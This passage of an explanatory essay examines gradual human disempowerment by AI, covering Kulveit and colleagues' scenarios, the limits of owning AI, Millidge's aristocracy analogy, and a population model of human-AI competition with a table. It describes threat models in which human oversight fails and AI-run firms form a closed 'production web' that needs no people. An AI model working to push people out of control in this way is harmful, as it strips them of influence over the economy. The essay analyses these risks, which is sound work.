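Kulveit and colleagues think people might become wealthier, at least for a time, while losing influence. In their worse scenario, people struggle to afford basic needs, or live like cattle on an industrial farm, inside a system they neither understand nor influence. Managers and officials could bring this about without any AI planning it, by repeatedly choosing the cheaper or faster option.

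*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A strike, a financial crash or a new law could interrupt that process. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that a country that restricted AI would fall behind its rivals, so restrictions would need international agreement to last.

### Why owning AI may not be enough

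AI could be more than a tool even if people own every AI system. An owner who can't understand or check what a system does has little control over it, even with the right to switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do so much work, so quickly, that close human oversight could fail.

Competition can also reduce the owners' influence without anyone breaking the law. Suppose two equally large investment funds each earn 20 percent a year. One pays a quarter of its earnings to its human owners, and the other reinvests everything. After fifty years, the second fund is more than eight times as large as the first. The second fund has owners too, but if they never spend its money or direct its investments, the economy increasingly produces whatever helps such funds grow.

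Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting in a strong position. Owning much of today's wealth doesn't guarantee control of an economy that grows mostly through new kinds of business. Dividends could still support people without giving them a say in what the economy does.

### What happens when AI depends on human demand

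Livestock show how a population can become enormous without threatening its keepers. People and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle are numerous because people want beef and milk. Cattle can't exclude all of humanity, because farmers would keep fewer of them if there were fewer people to feed.

We can add this dependence to the competition equations. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AI systems. Each person's demand supports d AI systems, and E is the number that could keep running without human demand.

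Growth of people = rH × [1 − (H + αA) / K]

Growth of AI = sA × [1 − A / (dH + E)]

Here s is AI's growth rate, and r, K and α have the same meanings as before, with α giving AI's effect on people. If E is zero, the human population settles at

**H = K / (1 + αd)**,

which is always above zero. With K at 1,000, α at 0.1 and d at 10, there are 500 people and 5,000 AI systems. If each person's demand supports 100 systems instead, only 91 people remain. Dependence on human demand prevents exclusion in this model, but it doesn't prevent crowding.

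AI might also give people more than it takes, as crops do, which would make α negative. If α were −0.05 and d were again 10, the same land would support 2,000 people.

When E is above zero, the human population settles at (K − αE) / (1 + αd). The table again uses α = 0.1 and d = 10.

| AI systems that need no human demand (E) | People | All AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 7,500 |
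| 8,000 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

People can recover from rarity only if E is below K/α, which is 10,000 here. This limit doesn't depend on d, so the number of other AI systems serving human customers doesn't affect it.

E would rise if AI-run companies bought mainly from one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies form a closed "production web" that needs no human workers or customers. Military competition could also raise E if governments kept buying AI to match their rivals, regardless of what their citizens wanted. To need no human help, AI would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that maintain it. People still do much of that work, so E is probably close to zero today.

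In the model, everyone's demand counts equally, but a person with no money creates no demand in a market. AI that works for rich customers affects that person the same way as AI that works for nobody. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted thousands of Highland tenants to make room for sheep. The tenants lost the land even though the sheep owned nothing and had owners who controlled their breeding.
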